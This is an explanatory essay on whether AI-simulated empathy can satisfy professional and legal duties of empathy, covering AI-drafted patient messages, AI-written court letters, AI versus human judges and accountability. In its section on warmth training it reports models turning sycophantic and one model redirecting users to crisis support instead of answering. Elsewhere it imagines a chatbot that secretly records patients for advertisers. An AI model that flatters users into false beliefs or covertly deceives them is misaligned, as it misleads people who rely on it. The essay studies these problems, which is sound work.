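Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it triggers responses in the patient that only a being attuned to her should trigger. Their clearest example is a person with dementia who believes an AI's empathy is real and feels better as a result. They would rather arrange supervised visits with real pets, or use AI to connect the person with other people, because they think that helping someone through deception fails to respect them. Inzlicht and colleagues, who otherwise praise empathic AI, agree that using it without disclosure is "dishonest and manipulative".

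*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes up the wider question. Its co-authors include Perry and Montemayor, who had both already argued that it does matter. It is harder to say why the absence of feeling should matter to a patient who never finds out. One possible reason comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experience they like, without their being able to tell that none of it is real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter it, because they want contact with reality as well as pleasant experiences. If he is right, the absence of feeling matters even to that patient.

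The comparison fits the person with dementia well but the woman with the red line poorly, because she knew she was writing to a machine. Inzlicht and colleagues compare people like her to viewers who become absorbed in a television character, whom nobody considers deceived. But viewers don't usually rely on a character's advice to decide whether to see a doctor.

Some sentences are misleading even when everyone knows an AI wrote them. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* calls an AI's reply untruthful if it reads as though the AI shares an emotion. "That would frighten most people" is about the patient and may well be true, while "My heart breaks for you" is about the writer's own feelings. A developer could train a system to prefer the first kind, and the replies would probably lose little, since readers who know that an AI wrote them discount shared feeling anyway.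 Doctors also say conventional things they don't feel, but a doctor who says "I'm so sorry" is at least capable of feeling sorry.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, separates deception about the outside world from two kinds that concern the robot itself. A robot may display an inner state that it lacks, or it may hide one that it has. He doubts that displaying a state the robot lacks should count as deception, because he thinks consistent behaviour is our only evidence of inner states. He considers hiding a state a form of betrayal. An example would be a chatbot that comforts a patient while secretly recording what she says for advertisers. This seems the more serious risk for a clinic, and it has little to do with whether the chatbot feels anything.

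Members of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism*, a study of attitudes to medical AI, had different views of simulated empathy. One wanted to avoid misleading vulnerable patients, but weighed this against the benefit to patients who have no family or staff available. Two others thought an AI might be easier to confide in because it wouldn't judge them.

### If simulated empathy becomes normal

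Many kind replies from AI could change what people expect of care, even if no single reply harms anyone. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that if patients come to prefer simulated empathy, medicine may start to treat empathy as a technical performance and value human presence less. They add that people tend to think less of a task once a machine does it. Montemayor and colleagues fear this enough to object to the word "empathy" for such systems, even when patients know what they are using. They would accept an AI that works like a smart journal and helps people reflect on their feelings, if its name described what it does. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer human hours, and calling a product empathic gives them an excuse to do so.

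*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts damage outside medicine too. Asking a friend for sympathy is an imposition, and the friend may offer unwanted advice instead. An AI is always available and asking it bothers no one, so people may stop asking each other for sympathy and so get less practice at giving it. Inzlicht and colleagues raise the same possibility and compare it to losing one's sense of direction by relying on GPS. They also think people used to inexhaustible sympathy might find ordinary sympathy disappointing.

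These writers are forecasting a change that none of them has measured. Part of it began before chatbots. Medical schools were already teaching empathy as a set of behaviors, and doctors' employers already had commercial reasons to want it. Ranisch and Salloch themselves allow that some change may be welcome if the norms of medicine are seen as means to healing. On that view, a new form of comfort is acceptable if patients do as well or better with it.

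That test leaves out the expectation that Montemayor and colleagues want their objection to protect, which is that someone who is suffering ought to receive a human response. Many people would think something had gone wrong in a hospital where nobody expected this any more, even if its patients recovered well. This is a reason for legislators and professional bodies to be careful about what they allow to replace a clinician's attention, but it doesn't show that any particular reply breaches an existing rule.

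### Which premise fails for which rule

The argument's first premise fails for conduct rules that describe behaviour, such as the British requirement that doctors be kind and courteous. A doctor who feels nothing can meet this requirement by acting in the right ways, so an AI's lack of feeling is no reason to reject its reply. The code binds only the doctor, though, not the chatbot.

Conduct rules that ask for compassion or dedication can reasonably be read as requiring doctors to be concerned for their patients. On that reading, the premise about what empathy involves holds if it means concern. It is false if it means shared feeling, because doctors too exhausted to share a patient's feelings would then breach the code. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI can be concerned for someone. On present evidence, a chatbot that only writes replies is not, so its replies fall short of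 compassion. That could change with systems that keep track of a patient and act on her behalf, even if nobody ever finds out whether they feel anything.

Under a consideration rule, the first premise fails again, because the duty is to weigh a person's circumstances, which a juror can do without being moved. Justice Campbell's remarks in *Damte* are the exception. If a decision-maker must actually apply compassion and engage the heart, the first two premises hold, and an AI could meet the standard only if it had something like feelings.

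Identity rules don't require empathy, so even a chatbot proven to feel sorrow for its users would not be licensed to practise therapy in Illinois.

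## Whose empathy is it when a person signs words an AI wrote?

Professional codes bind doctors, not chatbots, so an AI's kind words can help a doctor meet her duty only if they become hers in some way. Most obviously, she can send them under her own name. Many American clinicians can now do this because their medical record software drafts replies to patients.

### How a drafted reply reaches the patient

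American patients often write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that the pandemic increased message volume by 157% and that it has stayed high, often keeping clinicians at work after hours.

Epic, which makes record software for hospitals and clinics, offers a drafting tool called Art. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Art reads the patient's message and relevant parts of the medical record, then drafts a reply. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank page, and can change anything before sending. The patient then sees a message from her doctor, which may or may not mention AI, depending on the health system.

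Epic's *Real results right now* reports that more than 85% of the company's customers are using its AI in 2026, but that figure covers all its AI tools. For drafted replies alone, Epic's chief executive gave an earlier count of a million drafts a month across 150 health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*.

Clinicians didn't use most of the early drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 clinicians at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and changes to the model's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%. Hu and colleagues found similar averages in other pilots, though usage in one later reached 36%. These pilots mostly used GPT-4, so clinicians may use more drafts now.

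Clinicians seem to send few AI drafts unedited. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all the drafts, clinicians made little or no change to about one in seven of the drafts they used.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 messages with the help of drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% thought the drafts were safe. The simulation probably overstates the problem, since people may take less care with invented patients than with their own, but it shows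 that a signature doesn't guarantee a careful reading.

### Which parts the doctor writes

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, reports that they valued the AI drafts as a "compassionate starting point". The drafts didn't save them time on replies, which became longer. Hu and colleagues note examples from this study in which physicians kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. In those replies, the doctor delegated to the AI the warmth that a duty of kindness requires of her.

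The substance of a reply does need a doctor. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of the doctors' editing adapted generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations. Sarah Preum, a co-author of the study, concludes that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

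Clinicians may notice a cold tone more readily than a missing instruction. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they didn't. An automated check flagged a lack of empathy 4 percentage points less often in the used drafts, but flagged a failure to direct the patient to more urgent care 1.1 points more often. The second difference amounts to one or two messages, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, a kind tone may make clinicians more likely to accept drafts with this error.

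### What patients think of drafted messages

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants read up to three imaginary exchanges, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the others, and physicians checked them and barely changed them. Some replies had a label crediting a human or an AI, sometimes falsely, and others had no label.

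On five-point scales, the AI's replies scored 0.30 higher than the physicians' for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for the reader felt. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the AI or a physician had written the reply. An honestly labelled AI reply would therefore still score about 0.17 higher for satisfaction than an honestly labelled physician's reply. The label's effect was also no larger for messages about possible cancer than for messages about a refill, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

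Patients were about as satisfied with messages labeled as human-written as with unlabeled ones, probably because they assume their doctor wrote the unlabeled ones. Cavalier and colleagues argue that health systems should disclose AI use even if satisfaction dips, because patients have a right to know where their information comes from and already have less power than their clinicians.

Participants then ranked five ways to disclose the AI's involvement. The largest share, 33% of the 893 respondents, put "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first, and Duke is adopting it. That wording is fair if Dr. T. rewrote half the draft but misleading if Dr. T. only pressed send, and the patient can't tell which happened. The survey also didn't test whether the wording avoids the drop in satisfaction. It may not, since Reis's readers rated advice from a physician and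 an AI together no higher than advice from an AI alone.

All these findings come from volunteers who read about situations that weren't theirs, and who were older and better educated than the panel members who didn't respond. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviewed no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

### AI as a coach

An AI can also help someone who has already begun to write. In 2023 Ashish Sharma and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online platform where people support one another. Half used a program that suggested phrases to add or replace as they replied to distressed users' posts. Their replies scored 19.6% higher for empathy than those of volunteers who wrote alone, and the gain was 38.9% among people who said they found giving support difficult. The trial took place outside the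 live platform, so it couldn't show whether the replies helped anyone in distress.

With the hospital tools, the AI writes first. TalkLife's volunteers had to respond to the person before the program improved their wording, but a doctor using Art sees a finished response before she has thought of her own. Clinicians still report some of the same gains. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, more than 90% of nurses thought the drafts improved empathy and tone. In another study they reviewed, AI drafts edited by retina specialists scored best for overall quality, but unedited GPT-3.5 replies scored higher for empathy, so editing may remove some warmth.

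Coaching seems more compatible with a duty of kindness, because the concern comes from the helper and the AI supplies only skill. Medical schools do much the same when they teach students what to say to a grieving family.

### A condolence message

In February 2023, a few days after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's college of education emailed the college's students about the shooting. The message urged them to look after one another, and a line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Students were angry, an associate dean apologised for poor judgment, and two administrators stepped back from their duties during a review.

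The office had disclosed the AI's help, and the advice in the message was unobjectionable. But approving decent words and being honest about their source was not enough. A condolence message conveys almost no information. It is meant to show that somebody stopped to think about the people receiving it, and the disclosure at the bottom suggested that nobody had. Press officers have long drafted such messages for deans without causing outrage, but they have to think about the deaths in order to write about them.

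### Remorse in court

An apology letter at sentencing is meant to help the judge assess the writer's remorse. In February 2026 Michae Ngaire Win appeared in court in Christchurch, New Zealand, for burning down her rented home and for assault, among other offences. Her lawyer offered letters of apology. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that Judge Tom Gilbert had asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge. The results convinced him that hers came from AI "with tweaks around the edges". Win admitted using AI to help.

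Her lawyer argued that some defendants can't find the right words. Judge Gilbert partly agreed, calling AI a good tool for people who are less good with words, but he thought its use "undermines the sentiments", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. Even the prosecutor accepted that using AI didn't prove she wasn't sorry. From a starting point of 45 months, Gilbert deducted 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Her lawyer had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have shortened the sentence by a little over two more months.

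Her use of ChatGPT doesn't fully explain those two months. She had also offered to pay reparation but had saved nothing towards it since her guilty pleas, which is a reason to doubt her remorse whoever wrote the letters. Gilbert's remark that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" suggests that he gave the letters no weight, rather than counting them against her. That seems right, because anyone can get such a letter in seconds, so it can't help a judge tell whether a defendant is sorry.

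Character references raise a slightly different problem, because a referee is supposed to know the defendant. In *DPP v Khan*, an Australian case from 2024, the defendant's brother apparently wrote that he had known him "personally and professionally for an extended period" and praised his aversion to disorder. Law Society Journal's *ChatGPT infiltrates Australian courtroom* reports that Justice Mossop suspected a language model, because a brother would normally mention the relationship. He found it hard to know what weight, if any, to give such a reference. In a passage that Meridian Lawyers quotes, he also told defence lawyers to find out how a reference was written.

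The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) goes further, requiring a character reference to reflect the writer's own knowledge and state that generative AI did not produce or rephrase its content. Writers may still use AI for preparatory work, and software that only corrects spelling or translates is exempt. The state's Local Court adopted the same rules in January 2026. In Ireland, without relying on such a rule, a judge told a man in October 2026 to go back to ChatGPT for a better reference, according to the Irish Examiner's *Go back to ChatGPT to get a better reference than that* (2026).

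After a driver in Arizona shot Christopher Pelkey dead in a road-rage encounter, Pelkey's sister made an AI avatar of him that addressed the court at the driver's sentencing. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that an appeal court found that the video carried "undue emotional weight", while the sister insisted that her brother's sentiment was the same. The court ordered a new sentencing because the video was unreliable, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… you think?*. Pelkey's sister may well have known what he would have said, but he could not read the words and agree to them.

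### When the words become the sender's own

People often use words they didn't write, such as the verse in a greeting card or a speech by a speechwriter, and we don't usually think the feeling belongs to the card company. So a sentence can express a doctor's concern even if she didn't type it. But her signature alone doesn't show that she means the message, since she can sign and be answerable for one she never opened.

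At a minimum, the doctor should read the patient's message as well as the draft before signing. The British code requires doctors to listen to patients and acknowledge their concerns. If Art reads the patient's frightened message and the doctor only skims the reply, she is acknowledging a fear she doesn't know about. She hasn't listened, however kind the reply is. The patient can't check whether the doctor read her message, much as she can't tell whether a person's review of an automated decision was real or token. Illinois avoids relying on therapists' diligence by limiting what they may hand to AI.

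Knowing the patient matters too, though less than it does for a referee in court. Art can look up a diagnosis in the record, but the doctor may remember that this patient plays down her symptoms. Adding one line, "I know you don't like to make a fuss, so please do tell me if your hands hurt", would make a mostly generated message recognisably the doctor's. A locum couldn't write that line but could still send a kind message in good faith.

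I would give the most weight to readiness to follow up. Suppose the draft ends by inviting the woman to write again if her joints get worse. By sending it, the doctor has made an offer, whether or not she noticed. If the woman writes back and the doctor sees her on Monday, it hardly matters whether the doctor or the software first thought of the offer. But if her next message gets another warm draft and no appointment, the concern was never the doctor's in any meaningful sense. By the same test, money Win put aside each week for the owners of the house would have been better evidence of remorse than a handwritten letter.

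### If only the patient's benefit matters

Some people would say none of this matters to the woman with the red line. She needs a clear and kind explanation, which her doctor's office didn't send. Cavalier's participants felt more cared for by the AI's replies, and it would be odd to withhold such replies from patients to preserve the doctor's authenticity.

Some evidence suggests a practical benefit in cases like hers. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses Art to draft comments on test results. It reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when clinicians started from a draft, and that clinicians saved an average of nine seconds per comment. But clinicians chose when to use the drafts and may have used them for simpler results. Some patients may also have stopped asking because a message wrongly reassured them.

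The benefit view seems mostly right for explaining a result to a patient. If the explanation is correct and the patient understands it, little is lost because software wrote it. The view works less well for a promise of care, since much of the benefit depends on what the doctor does later. It doesn't fit a remorse letter, because the letter isn't meant to comfort the judge who reads it.

The view itself gives doctors a reason to read what they sign. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death if left uncorrected.

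## Does showing empathy mean exercising judgment?

A draft message can sound caring and still put a cancer patient at risk, so its tone is a poor guide to how well anyone thought about the patient. This matters even more under a consideration rule, because the rule's main purpose is to ensure that the case is weighed.

Suppose a man receives a monthly allowance for looking after his disabled mother. He must return a review form every year, and the agency stops the payments if the form is late, unless he had a good reason. This year it arrives 19 days late. A discharge summary in his file shows that he spent those weeks in hospital with sepsis. The agency's software writes a letter that thanks him for looking after his mother, acknowledges that caring for a parent can be exhausting and lonely, and apologises for adding to his worries. The letter then tells him that his payments will stop because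 his form was late, and gives the number of a carers' helpline.

The letter is kind and fluent, but the decision is wrong under the agency's own rule because it didn't take into account his good reason for sending the form late. Two curt lines would have served him better: "Your form was late. You were in hospital, so your payments will continue."

If the kind letter also said "We were so sorry to read about your time in hospital," observers would probably rate it higher for empathy, since it would respond to something that happened to him. But it would also be clearer evidence of bad judgment, because the letter would mention his hospital stay even though it hadn't affected the decision. The Canadian officers who expressed sympathy for Ronica Blugh and Lily Camero made much the same mistake. The mistake is harder to see in the letter without that sentence. The man may assume that anyone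 who wrote so considerately had read his whole file, and may decide not to appeal.

Legal documents can also look well judged when they aren't. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as dates and parties with over 97% accuracy, but all three models analysed the substance badly. The examiners noticed that the best rulings resembled authentic ones, and that a non-expert might think a professional had drafted them. Newer models would probably analyse the cases better, but readers still couldn't tell whether they had from how professional a ruling looked.

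A better test is to change the facts and see whether the result changes. If the agency's software refuses the man's claim with or without the discharge summary, it probably gave the summary no weight. But it may have given the summary too little weight to change the result, so a tester should also try a stronger reason, such as three months in a coma. If no reason ever changes the result, the software isn't weighing reasons.

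### What sways judges and what sways AI

Legal scholars ran this kind of test on judges before anyone ran it on a chatbot. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions, which varied whether the defendant was more or less sympathetic, in ways that had no legal relevance, and whether precedent favoured him.

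Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

With about 15 judges per defendant, these results are imprecise. If roughly half the judges in each group upheld the decision, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/15 + 0.25/16), or about 18 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 80 points. Sympathy probably did affect the decisions, but the size of its effect is very uncertain, and the experiment had too few judges to rule out a moderate effect of precedent. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports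 the opposite result for 91 students at elite American law schools, who followed the law rather than their sympathies in the same experiment.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the students. Mousicos (2025) reports in *Study*, a news article on the experiment, that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs.

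Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two scholars lightly edited. The agency's second letter follows the same pattern, except that it was wrong about the law and GPT-4o was right.

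Posner has since tested newer models, including GPT-5, on a case that human judges had already decided. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which they had to choose which jurisdiction's law applied. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and made none.

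| Who decided | Case | Did the law sway decisions? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes appeal | Not detectably | Yes |
| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Yes | Not detectably |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Yes | No |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| Newer models, including GPT-5 | Car accident | Yes, without error | No |

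In their summary, Posner and Saran attribute GPT-4o's rigidity to its architecture, but a larger study suggests that the instructions matter a good deal. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict judges' decisions made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

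Models that write warm letters can still decide cases without being influenced by sympathetic facts. An agency could therefore make its refusal letters gentler without changing any outcome.

### Were the judges wise or biased?

A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the first experiment shows the judges' "manifest fallibility", their "superior wisdom", or perhaps both. Posner leans towards wisdom, and asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges generally judge better than students, and GPT-4o decides like a student, it may lack something judges learn, such as a sense of when following precedent would be unjust.

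The weak step is inferring that someone who is better overall is also better at this particular task. An experienced surgeon is better at surgery than a student, but may be worse at washing her hands. The judges also didn't mention the defendant's character in their reasons, so either they didn't notice its influence or they didn't want to defend it. Either way, an appeal court can't review a ground that a judge never mentions.

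In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz describes an experiment in which judges decided whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counted as forging an identification document. Some judges read that the defendant had entered the country to pay for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant, and others read that he had been hired to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. His motive influenced their answers. Katz points out that the motive may well matter to the sentence but has no bearing on whether a pasted visa is a forgery. Sympathy for the defendant would therefore be an error in deciding the forgery question but proper in sentencing.

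On this account, the judges in the war crimes appeal probably made an error, since the researchers had chosen traits irrelevant to the legal question. But hardship is sometimes relevant. The agency's rule makes an exception for good reasons, so a decision-maker who ignored the carer's illness would be misapplying the rule.

Katz also found that people relied less on sympathy when he told them to focus on a legal rule's plain meaning than when he told them to consider the drafter's intention or good policy. In one of his cases, participants decided whether a person who left out containers of drinking water, for either hikers or drug smugglers, was littering. Sympathy swayed laypeople in all four of his cases and 339 legal practitioners in two of them. Focusing on the text would also have helped the carer, because a reader who focused on the words "good reason" would have looked for one.

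Errors are harder to identify when the law is open-ended. In Posner's later experiment, any departure from the law counts as an error, but some legal tests deliberately leave room for discretion, and a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using it. In sentencing, researchers usually have no correct answer to compare with. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. That is an advantage for defendants who might otherwise draw a harsh judge, but it doesn't show whether a model would have responded to a mitigating fact.

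### Does a warm manner cost accuracy?

If the carer asks a chatbot for advice about his refusal, it may agree with him too readily, which is almost the opposite of a judge's rigidity. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warm makes this problem worse. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 real chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

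The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief.

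*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), reproduces some of the warm answers. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one model apologized for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for pointing it out, and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

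The carer could easily trigger the same problem. If he writes that he feels awful and supposes nothing can be done because the form was late, he expresses both sadness and a mistaken belief. If the reply comforted him by agreeing, he would lose the allowance. His wording may matter too, since AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that users' apparent certainty affects how readily models agree with them.

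To check whether any extra training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. But a terse style may itself suit factual questions, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the replies unchanged. The unchanged replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. One model's score on a maths test, for example, fell from 82% to 55% after training on the unchanged replies and to 59% after the warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly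 blame the mismatch between casual conversations and exam-style questions. When they trained the same model on warm replies to material resembling the tests, its maths score stayed at 82%.

The title overstates the results. Even with the better-matched training material, the warm versions of all three models scored lower than the originals on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. Versions that varied their tone with the task outscored the warm versions in every case. Uniform warmth may therefore still do some harm, although much of the damage in the earlier study could have come from the training itself.

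It isn't clear whether either result holds for current models. The largest model that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained was GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues trained only small ones. Leading developers use more elaborate training, which may balance warmth and accuracy better. Excessive agreement persists, though. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites a test of 11 models that affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That test didn't isolate warmth, so it can't show that friendliness was the cause.

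A model can probably be both warm and accurate if developers instruct it to be both. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they instructed it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it did better on trivia than under any other instruction they tried.

They also found that accuracy fell in five of the six model versions they tested when they added emotional remarks to medical questions. One model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering, just as the agency's letter gave the carer a helpline number instead of a decision about his time in hospital.

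### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that empathy is a good guide to decisions even when a person feels it. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares emotional empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel it most readily for people who are close to us or like us. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers, so one child with a name and a photograph can move us more than a thousand anonymous children.

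One of Bloom's examples is an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. People who only had to decide what to do mostly left her in her place on the waiting list. People who first imagined how she felt were much more likely to move her ahead of children who had a better claim. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare but using reason to decide how to help them.

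If Bloom is right, a rule that required officials to share applicants' feelings would favour applicants who are good at arousing them. A carer who writes well would keep his allowance more often than one who only fills in the boxes. The sympathy experiments with judges give him some support, although Klerman and Spamann's judges showed no such effect. Bloom's argument is a reason to be wary of Justice Campbell's call in *Damte* for decision-makers to engage the heart.

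Rational compassion requires good reasoning about the carer's situation. The software's kind letter contains only compassionate wording, so it doesn't show that the software exercised judgment.

Many lawyers and judges think feeling has a place in good judgment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Justice Brennan, who dissented in *California v. Brown*, held that sensitivity to one's passionate responses is a desirable part of judging. Justice Robert Jackson thought a dispassionate judge was as mythical as "Santa Claus or Uncle Sam or Easter bunnies". Bloom could accept Jackson's remark, which means only that judges can't avoid emotion. Brennan's view that emotion is desirable in judging needs an explanation of what emotion contributes.

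One such account is that empathy uncovers facts that the file omits. Suppose the carer's file contained no discharge summary and he had written only "was unwell" on the form. An officer who weighed that file impartially would find almost nothing in his favour, but one who tried to imagine his month might wonder why a man who had never missed a deadline missed this one, and ring him. Chida's supervisor discovered his patient's worry in much the same way. Deciding strictly on the file is therefore unfair to people who are bad at describing their troubles.

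Bloom could reply that the officer needs only curiosity and some understanding of other people, and doesn't have to share the man's distress. That seems logically right. But people who feel concern may be more likely to make the call at the end of a long day. None of the sympathy experiments could show whether sympathy helps people look for evidence in this way, because the researchers gave every participant all the facts and measured only how sympathy affected the way they weighed them.

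A rule could therefore set different duties at different stages. Before deciding, an official should look for anything that might help the applicant, which takes some imagination about the applicant's life. When deciding, the official should give each fact the weight the rule allows, however moving it is. An agency can enforce the first duty without examining anyone's feelings, for example by requiring a phone call before every refusal, though software could make that call too.

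### When kindness is evidence of judgment

Before software wrote letters, a kind and specific refusal was hard to write without reading the file, so it was some evidence that an official had done so. A language model can now write considerately about a mother's illness after a simple deadline check has decided the case. The order of events therefore matters more than the wording. Sympathy added after the decision can't have influenced it, but a kind question that brings out her hospital stay beforehand is part of judging the case well.

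Kind words are also better evidence of judgment when they come with a reason the applicant can check. "We are sorry you were in hospital, but you left a month before the form was due" shows why the illness didn't help his case, and he can dispute the dates. "We understand how difficult this must be" could appear in any refusal and contains no reason for him to check.

Even specific reasons may not be the real ones. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drove its decision. Spamann and Klöhn's judges also left out of their reasons the factor that seems to have swayed them most. An agency can check an AI's reasons directly by giving it thousands of files in which only one fact differs, as Katz and Zamir did with their models. It can't easily do this with an officer, who would recognise the second file.

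This check is especially important because software repeats its mistakes. An officer who overlooks a page makes a mistake in one case, and a colleague might catch the next, but a program that doesn't read attachments will send a kind refusal to every claimant whose only excuse is in one.

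## Why might a rule need a person who can answer for the decision?

Suppose the agency repairs its software so that it reads every attachment, gives illness the weight the rule allows, and writes letters that observers rate as kinder than any officer's. It still makes occasional mistakes, as any decision-maker does, and it wrongly stops the carer's payments. He would reasonably want to know who is responsible. This is the accountability objection, and it would apply even if an AI's empathy were flawless, because a kind letter gives him nobody to hold to account.

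People who raise the objection may want different things. The carer may want someone to face consequences, such as an official he can sue or report, much as a patient can ask a regulator to strike off a bad doctor. He may want someone who can explain the refusal, answer his questions and change her mind. Or he may feel that whoever stops a man's income should feel how serious that is. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A call-centre worker can answer his questions without having any power over the result, and an official can lose her job over a refusal she never thought about.

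### What is the person there for?

Lawyers call someone who takes part in an individual automated decision a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require such a person without specifying the person's job. The paper identifies nine possible jobs, and displayed empathy could help with only some of them.

| What the person is there to do | Could displayed empathy do it? |
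|---|---|
| Correct errors and bias, or adapt the result to an unusual case | Only indirectly, if a kind question brings out a missing fact |
| Take over when the system fails | No |
| Give reasons for the decision | It can make reasons easier to accept, but can't supply them |
| Protect the dignity of the person affected | Partly, if dignity depends on how people are treated |
| Take responsibility | No |
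| Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Yes, though the risks may remain |
| Slow the process down | No |
| Keep a human in work | No |
| Help people deal with the system | Yes |

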